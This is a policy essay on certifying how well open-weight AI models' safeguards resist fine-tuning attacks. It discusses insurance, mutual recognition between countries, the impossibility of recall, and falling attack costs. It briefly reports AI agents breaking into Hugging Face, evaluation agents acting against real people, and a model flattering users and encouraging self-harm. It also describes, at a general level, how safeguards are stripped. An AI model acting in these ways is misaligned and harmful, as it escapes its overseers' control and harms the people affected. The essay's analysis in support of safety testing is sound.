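Accountants and engineers buy insurance against professional mistakes, and insurers could probably cover a certifier's everyday errors in the same way. Disasters are much harder to price. Suppose one certificate in eight is wrong, one wrong certificate in 100 leads to serious harm, courts hold the certifier liable in one of five such cases, and the average award is $100 million. The expected cost is $25,000 per certificate, which is small beside the cost of testing. If one wrong certificate in 10 led to serious harm, the expected cost would be $250,000.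 Insurers have no claims history, so they can't tell which figure is closer.

Professional liability insurance usually covers claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened years earlier. People could still be using Heron in ten years, so its certifier would have to keep paying premiums long after it had spent its one-time fee. One new attack might also defeat every certified model that uses the same safeguard, and an insurer could face claims on all of them at once.

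Insurers would probably cap payouts and exclude biological attacks, as they might in developers' policies. Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. American plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and federal law caps their liability beyond that. Certifiers could likewise rely on private insurance for ordinary mistakes, an industry fund for larger ones, and public money for a catastrophe.

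## Would one country's certificate count in another?

Once Heron's developer uploads the weights in one country, people in nearly every other country can download them. If only the developer's home country recognizes the certificate, every other government has to repeat the tests or go without certification. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and their developers don't have to join a voluntary British or American scheme. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

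### What a government can reach

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model called Egret without a certificate that is required under another country's law. That country could act against the developer, the website that hosts the file, cloud companies or businesses that use Egret. It could also stop its own agencies from buying products that contain Egret.

The June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much power the United States has over a developer at home. The Commerce Department required a license for any foreigner to use the models. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The Harvard Law Review considers it unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, but the order worked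 because Anthropic runs the models on its own servers.

It would not work on Egret. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that any company in any country could download and run. CAISI dates the published weights to June 16. The Commerce Department had already put Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to a company. Being listed can make it harder for a developer to get chips, but it can't stop the developer from publishing a model's weights.

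Export controls are the wrong tool for Egret because they govern what leaves a country, and Egret is coming in. They could apply to an American open-weight model before release. Khawam thinks such controls can work only at the right chokepoints. According to an essay in Just Security, controls on open models would be porous and could reduce American influence.

The hosting website is easier to reach. An American court could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Egret. Casual users might give up, but an attacker could get the file from a Chinese site or from someone who had already downloaded it.

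Cloud companies matter more as models grow. Kimi K3 needs at least 16 high-end accelerators, so most people will use a model of that size on somebody else's machines. Axios reports that the Trump administration last year considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A certificate could be one way to meet such a condition. But a customer who rents bare machines and loads Egret privately would probably escape a rule like this, since the cloud company may not know what the machines are running.

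Cloud companies currently promise little. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

The Commerce Department has a program that can ban foreign technology from American supply chains, which could affect businesses that use Egret. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 it adopted a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Both measures depend on where the supplier is, and the Kaspersky ban applied no matter how well the software worked. Under a similar rule for AI, an excellent certificate would therefore not help a Chinese developer unless the rule exempted certified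 models.

A ban would also be hard to apply to derivatives. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model in June, built on Alibaba's Qwen. It's unclear whether a rule like the one for cars would treat that model as Brazilian or Chinese. A ban could also block useful models. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used a Chinese open-weight model because the American models it tried first refused to analyze some of the malicious code.

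Public buyers are the simplest case, because a government can require a certificate in its own contracts. Just Security describes how NIST's voluntary guidance on protecting sensitive information, SP 800-171, became a contract requirement for defense contractors. A NIST test for models could spread similarly, first through cloud companies and large customers and then through government purchasing.

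These rules don't affect someone who downloads Egret to misuse it. They affect people with something to lose, such as a cloud contract or a government customer, so a foreign developer still has a reason to want a certificate. Moonshot, for example, wants separate agreements with the larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3, so it has a commercial interest in being acceptable to foreign hosts. It would not want to pay for the same test in ten countries, which would cost $15.5 million at the $1.55 million per test estimated earlier.

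### How security certificates cross borders

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts another's tests or certificates. The closest precedent is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose members accept certificates issued in other member countries. The certificates cover the security of products such as firewalls and encrypted disks, which are checked against an international standard called the Common Criteria.

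Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries. Half of them issue certificates, and the other half only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* gives Britain's reasons, including weak demand from developers and the declining importance of testing individual products. A country can therefore benefit from the arrangement without paying for a certification program, as long as other countries keep issuing certificates.

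The Common Criteria have seven levels of assurance, and evaluators examine a product more deeply at higher levels. The arrangement's members generally recognize only the first two. They recognize higher levels when the product meets a "collaborative Protection Profile", a set of requirements for one type of product, written by an international group and endorsed by the arrangement's management committee. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a level 5 certificate without such a profile counts abroad as level 2. Members can also decline to rely on a certificate when a product will protect classified information.

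Level 2 includes a search for weaknesses, but only those that an attacker with basic skills and resources could exploit. Countries stop trusting foreign testers at about the point where the result depends on the testers' skill at attacking. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* notes that European countries also have a separate arrangement, SOG-IS. Its members accepted much deeper tests of smartcards from one another.

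Other countries would probably accept a certificate for Heron just as unevenly. They might accept a foreign laboratory's run of a standard attack suite fairly soon, since they could repeat it. They would be slower to accept a foreign expert team's word that it had spent $50,000 on its own attacks and found nothing.

### How members check one another

*302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a guide from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, describes how CCRA members check one another. Before a country can issue certificates, a team from other members follows at least two of its certifications and discusses them on site. The country is then reassessed periodically. Reviewers may read at least one certificate from each private certifier, interview its staff and visit its offices.

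The arrangement also had to adapt to private certifiers. Its rules require a government body to issue certificates or supervise whoever does. A new EU scheme transferred this work to private companies, and national bodies in the EU could not issue new certificates under their old schemes after February 27, 2026. As a compromise, a government body licenses each private certifier and reviews every certificate meant to carry the CCRA mark. If it finds a problem, the certificate loses the mark but remains valid in the EU.

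Private testers of AI models would need something similar. An independent verification organization designated by California would have a state agency's backing, but a French regulator would probably want a national body such as CAISI to vouch for each certificate, which CAISI does not currently do.

Using the same standard doesn't guarantee that countries will recognize each other's certificates. *Update on the IT Security Standards in China*, by the security testing company atsec, notes that China's standard GB/T 18336 is identical to the international version of the Common Criteria. But China isn't a member of the CCRA, so its certificates aren't recognized under the arrangement. Recognition depends on whether members can observe each other's work and trust what they see.

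### What AI testers would need first

The first need is results that agree. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores:

| Institute | School mathematics, before joint debugging | School mathematics, after | Reading comprehension |
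|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes' mathematics scores differed because their software read the answers differently and they let the model write different amounts of text. The institutes found this only by sharing code and reading the transcripts together. If the pass mark had been 95%, the model would at first have passed in one country and failed in two. After the correction, it would still have failed in Britain, but by less than the margin of error.

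The gap of more than nine points in reading comprehension arose instead because the American team spent longer improving its instructions to the model and had it reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. This wasn't a mistake, and in a test of dangerous ability the highest score would be the most useful one. A fine-tuning attack involves far more choices than a test like this one, which used ordinary questions with known answers, so institutes working separately should expect larger gaps.

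NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first common guidance from the institutes' international network, sensibly tells testers to always score answers the same way, but lets them vary how they draw answers out of a model when they want to find the most it can do. For Heron, every country would use the same grader, questions and pass mark. Each laboratory would run the shared attack suite, then try its own attacks, and the worst result from any country would count. This goes further than the guidance, which doesn't cover safeguard testing or red-teaming.

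UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a paper by Canada's institute on what evaluators should share. The paper favors openness about methods but would withhold hazardous datasets and jailbreak details. That is reasonable, but a foreign government would then also have to accept a pass based partly on attacks it had never seen.

Accepting another country's failing result takes much less trust than accepting a pass. If a Chinese laboratory reports that it broke Egret's safeguards, a British one can download the same file and repeat the attack. A report that every attack failed is harder to check. The proficiency test described earlier could help, with one country preparing the weakened models and another trying to break them. Neither would have to share its private attack methods, though the planted weaknesses would reveal some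 of what the sender knows.

Laboratories must also be able to contain what they test. UK AISI disclosed this year that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It has since tightened its security. Its disclosure is a good sign in a partner, but another country might still hesitate to send UK AISI unreleased weights or a version of a model trained to be harmful.

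Countries don't each need to repeat the entire test. An earlier section recommended that two laboratories attack every model, so a British laboratory and a Japanese one could both attack Heron, and other countries could rely on their results. That would cost the same as hiring two laboratories in one country, and the two teams would be less likely to share habits and blind spots.

### What the institutes have done together

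The network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Seven of them issue Common Criteria certificates, so they have experience vouching for tests to foreign governments.

Its second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third, in July 2025, was about testing AI agents. The published participant lists for both exercises omit the United States, though it hosted the network's members in San Diego that December. There the network dropped "Safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best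 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

Pairs of countries have gone further. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3 together. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI security in June. A search found no agreement in which one country promised to accept another's verdict on a model.

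None of the network's three exercises tested whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, either. UK AISI has studied the question by itself, and reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Repeating that study in a second country would be a good fourth exercise, since the models are public and a certifier would need the result.

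A Just Security article proposes making joint assessments like the one of Kimi K3 routine and inviting India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan to take part. It argues that if restrictions were based on such tests, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss them as American protectionism. Joint testing may persuade other governments, but probably not Beijing, because the same article calls for the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers. A testing program needs to be somewhat separate from that goal if Chinese companies are to submit models to it.

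### China's own testers

China has its own bodies for standards and testing. The committee TC260 writes its cybersecurity standards. These include a 2025 standard on labeling AI-generated content, according to a list from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards. In 2024, TC260 also published security requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. They call for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and at most 5% of a set it should.

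Western standards lack this sort of numerical pass mark. But the requirements cover services inside China, and many of the forbidden topics are political. The refusal rates are also for the model before any tampering, so Egret could pass in China and still fail Heron's test within an hour.

China also requires certification for some products. SESEC describes a catalogue of encryption products that must pass testing before companies can sell them or use them in government and critical infrastructure. The market regulator and the cryptography authority maintain the catalogue together. If China extended this approach to AI models, foreign developers might need a Chinese certificate as well as their own country's.

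The nearest Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities and research organizations formed in 2025. It isn't a member of the international network. A search found no fine-tuning tests published by an official Chinese body, though it may have missed documents in Chinese.

### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal would bring China and the United States into the same agreement. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should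 be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the third aim matters for certification, but the announcement doesn't mention open-weight models or certificates, or specify who would count as an independent expert. UK AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help those that can't afford their own testers.

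Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("Coalition of the Willing"), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable, which suggests that getting both will be hard. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

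The order of events may be a bigger problem. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law. The CCRA's founders, by contrast, already had national certification programs in the 1990s, and they agreed to accept results that they knew how to produce. No country yet issues certificates of fine-tuning resistance, so the Compact would have none to recognize.

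Mutual recognition could start with test reports, because governments will disagree about how much risk to accept. Britain might want Heron to withstand $50,000 of tampering while France wants $200,000. France couldn't accept the British certificate, but it could accept the British report as evidence up to $50,000 and ask only for tests of more expensive attacks. For that to work, participating countries would have to agree on what every report must contain.

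## What is a certificate worth when weights cannot be recalled?

A certifier that wrongly approves a coffee pot can limit the damage. When customers report that the pot overheats, the certifier withdraws the certificate, shops stop selling the pot, and the manufacturer asks buyers to send theirs back. Not everyone does, but each step reduces the number of dangerous pots in use.

Developers that host their own models can act even faster. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a host can update a model's safeguards after release, but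 this does not change downloaded copies.

| Step | Coffee pot | Heron, after people have downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Later checks | The certifier tests pots bought from shops | Still possible, because the certifier has the file |
| Withdrawing the certificate | Warns shops and buyers | Warns people who check |
| Ending supply | Shops stop selling the pot | The developer and the main hosting sites can delete the file, but other copies remain |
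| Repair | The manufacturer sends a new part | The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to use it |
| Recall | Buyers return the pot | Impossible |

The steps that survive mostly change what people know about Heron, and have little effect on what they can do with it.

Recalls also depend on owners wanting a safe product. A hospital running Heron would probably install a repaired version, but someone who wants help growing a pathogen would rather keep the faulty one. Notifying every user would not solve that problem.

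### How a certificate ages

Suppose Heron's certificate covers attacks costing up to $10,000, and the cost of the same training halves every two years. After four years, an attack that cost $10,000 costs $2,500. The weights have not changed, but many more people can afford to break the safeguards.

The real trend is a little faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Attackers also find better methods, so the same result takes less computing. With both effects,

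cost after t years = $10,000 ÷ (h^t × m^t)

where h is the yearly growth in computing per dollar, and m is how many times less computing the attack needs each year. Epoch's figure makes h 1.49.

No comparable figure for m was available, so the table uses two. The slower one assumes that the computing needed for an attack halves every two years. The faster one is based on three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). They imply that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance every six to eight months. The estimates are about building models, not breaking safeguards, so they are only an analogy.

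| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost halves every two years, same methods | $7,100 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Epoch's trend, same methods | $6,700 | $4,500 | $2,000 |
| Epoch's trend, attacks need half the computing every two years | $4,700 | $2,300 | $510 |
| Epoch's trend, attacks need half the computing every eight months | $2,400 | $560 | $32 |

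These curves are much smoother than reality. Epoch found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Epoch also used purchase prices, while most attackers would rent chips. Rental prices rose over the winter of 2025–26, so Heron's certificate would have become more conservative during those months.

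If half of the $10,000 pays for an engineer's time, cheaper chips don't reduce that half, but it can drop to almost nothing when somebody publishes the code.

Better methods probably arrive in jumps too. Heron's certificate could stay accurate for three years and then fail in an afternoon, when someone discovers an easy prompt that gets around the refusals. And once anyone posts a copy without safeguards, nobody else has to do the work of removing them.

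### Testing the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), comes closest to creating a recall power. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or its release, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

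Suppose the bill is law, Heron is large enough to fall under it, and its developer published the weights in March. In June, researchers remove the biology safeguards for $3,000, and Heron turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. If the developer has an IVO, the IVO must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could skip the usual notice and issue an order that takes effect when the developer receives it.

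The developer would then have to take down its own download page. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. That probably includes a website hosting the file for the developer, but probably not a stranger who downloaded Heron in April and has never dealt with the company.

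The bill's rule on modified models doesn't close this gap. An order would automatically cover versions of Heron that someone had fine-tuned, compressed, pruned or merged with another model, but it would bind only the developer and people working with the developer. An anonymous user could therefore post an altered copy without violating the order.

The time limits also suit a hosted model better. A developer can fix a hosted model within 45 or 90 days and put it back online, but a downloaded copy of Heron will still be dangerous when the order lapses. Keeping the order in force for four years would take about 15 renewals. The Secretary must rescind an order if the release would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without that order. Heron's developer could argue that putting Heron's page back up would add no risk, because everyone who wants the file already has it.

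The same power would be strong before release. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. An order issued the day before publication could keep Heron private for months. But the government would have to know about the danger by then, and a developer without an IVO might not warn it.

The bill's reporting rules for IVOs would be useful for any certifier. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that one of its earlier findings no longer holds, which is much faster than waiting for a yearly review. But the bill's publication rule covers only the regular reports. The seven-day reports would go to the government and the developer, so the people running Heron might never hear of them.

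### What could replace recall

In a staged release, a developer hosts a model first and publishes the weights later, so it can still withdraw the model in between. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, planning a gap of 11 days. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release, or access only for vetted users, when a model's risks are tolerable only with extra protection.

For a fine-tuning certificate, the first stage would have to let testers change the weights. It would also have to last much longer than 11 days, since outsiders took four months to correct the claims about TAR. The longer wait has a commercial cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open models about four months behind closed ones in general ability, so holding the weights back for another four months would double the lag for anyone who needs to run the model privately.

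A certificate can have an expiry date even though the weights can't be recalled. The certifier can also test beyond the attack budget it plans to certify, to allow for better attacks before that date. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) suggests this for a related problem, whether outsiders can extract personal data from a published model. The publisher of weights has to allow for future attacks at release, whereas the provider of a hosted service can respond when attacks improve.

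If computing and methods both improve at the fastest rates in the aging table, an attacker a year from now can do with $10,000 what costs $42,000 today. For its margin to cover two years, the certifier would have to test with attacks costing about $178,000 each, and to cover four years, more than $3 million each. A certifier has to try many attacks, so only the one-year margin looks affordable for a large model. A bigger budget also simulates cheaper chips much better than methods nobody has invented yet.

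A one-year certificate would mostly affect organizations that need a current one, such as cloud companies and government buyers. They could stop using Heron when it expired, or pay for a retest.

The certifier could rerun its strongest attacks every few months, add newly published ones, and publicly warn when the cost of removing Heron's safeguards falls below the certified figure. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the company first and wait for a fix before publicizing it. Waiting helps much less with open weights, because a fix can't change the copies that attackers already hold. A short delay could still give cloud companies time to look for altered versions of Heron on their machines.

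A warning can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received them. Heron's certifier should therefore publish the new cost and the harms affected, but keep the method private.

**Conditions on hosting platforms.** A hosting site could display each model's certificate with its date, and agree to remove the file if the certifier withdraws approval over a serious danger. Altered copies would be harder to find, because changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint. Tse and colleagues describe ways to hide a signal in the model itself so that people can trace its descendants, but say such signals are harder to preserve once the weights are public. Sites would also have to become stricter about models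 fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of such text models, and link to searches that find them on Hugging Face.

None of these substitutes gets a dangerous file back. Staged release does the most because it postpones the irreversible step.

### Whether a certificate creates false confidence

Some people will treat a certified model as a safe one. A cloud company might stop monitoring how customers use Heron, and a government might put off preparing for misuse. Tse and colleagues warn that tests of safeguards can mislead reviewers into thinking the safeguards are more durable than they are. The developer could correct that mistake later if it hosted the model, but a mistaken certificate for Heron could contribute to a release that cannot be undone.

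The danger grows if release decisions depend on the certificate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. That rule is sensible, but a certificate of fine-tuning resistance would be the evidence a developer needed, so the developer would have an incentive to interpret it generously.

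A certificate is still useful because developers are publishing weights anyway. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Users of models such as Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 have at most the developer's refusal rates to judge them by. A certificate that says "Heron withstood these attacks, up to $10,000 each, in December 2026" is narrow, but readers can check it, compare it with those of other models and see when it is out of date.

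A certificate's worth depends on how it changes what developers release. Suppose developers plan to release ten dangerous models but withhold three of them after they fail the test. Because of passing results, other developers release eight models they would have kept private, but one of the eight is dangerous and should have failed. That leaves eight dangerous open models instead of ten. If developers had released the failed models anyway, there would be 11, and certification would have made things worse.

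A dated, bounded certificate therefore seems better than none if the developer would publish the model regardless. It is a much weaker reason to publish a model the developer would otherwise have kept private.

### How long protection has to last

Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful if they delay attackers from getting an ability and give defenders time to prepare. Toner calls this kind of window an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. An ability that is expensive when it first appears soon becomes cheap and widely available, so Toner argues that governments should use the time to strengthen defenses instead of trying to block access indefinitely.

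AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured one such window in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

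Now suppose Heron is the first open-weight model to match the best closed ones at hacking. On AISI's figures, another open-weight model would normally reach that level four to seven months later. If that model has no working safeguards, attackers will use it instead, and Heron's safeguards will stop mattering for hacking. It is realistic to assume the newcomer will lack safeguards, since The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

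On that view, Heron's certificate has to hold for about seven months. Even at the fastest rates in the aging table, a $10,000 attack would still cost about $4,300 by then. A certifier that tested with two or three times the certified budget would have allowed for this drop in cost, though not for a sudden breakthrough.

Most open-weight models are not that far ahead. If Heron is only as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, its safeguards protect almost nobody from hackers, even on the day of release, because attackers already have an equally capable model that doesn't refuse. The certificate would still be useful to a company that doesn't want its own copy of Heron to help with attacks.

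AISI didn't try hard to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than it measured. It also doubts that the past can predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Being a few months behind may matter less to an attacker who cares about price. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was also less capable.

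AISI also warns against applying its findings to other abilities, and the difference matters most in biology. Companies can fix many software flaws in weeks, but the biological defenses Toner lists, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antivirals, could take years. If defenders needed three years, the cost of a $10,000 attack on Heron could fall to about $130 by then at the fastest rates of decline. To keep the cost at $10,000 until then, the safeguards would have to withstand an attack costing about $750,000 today. Even that would achieve little if another developer published an equally capable model without safeguards in the meantime, so a biology certificate protects the public only if developers of rival open-weight models have to earn one too.
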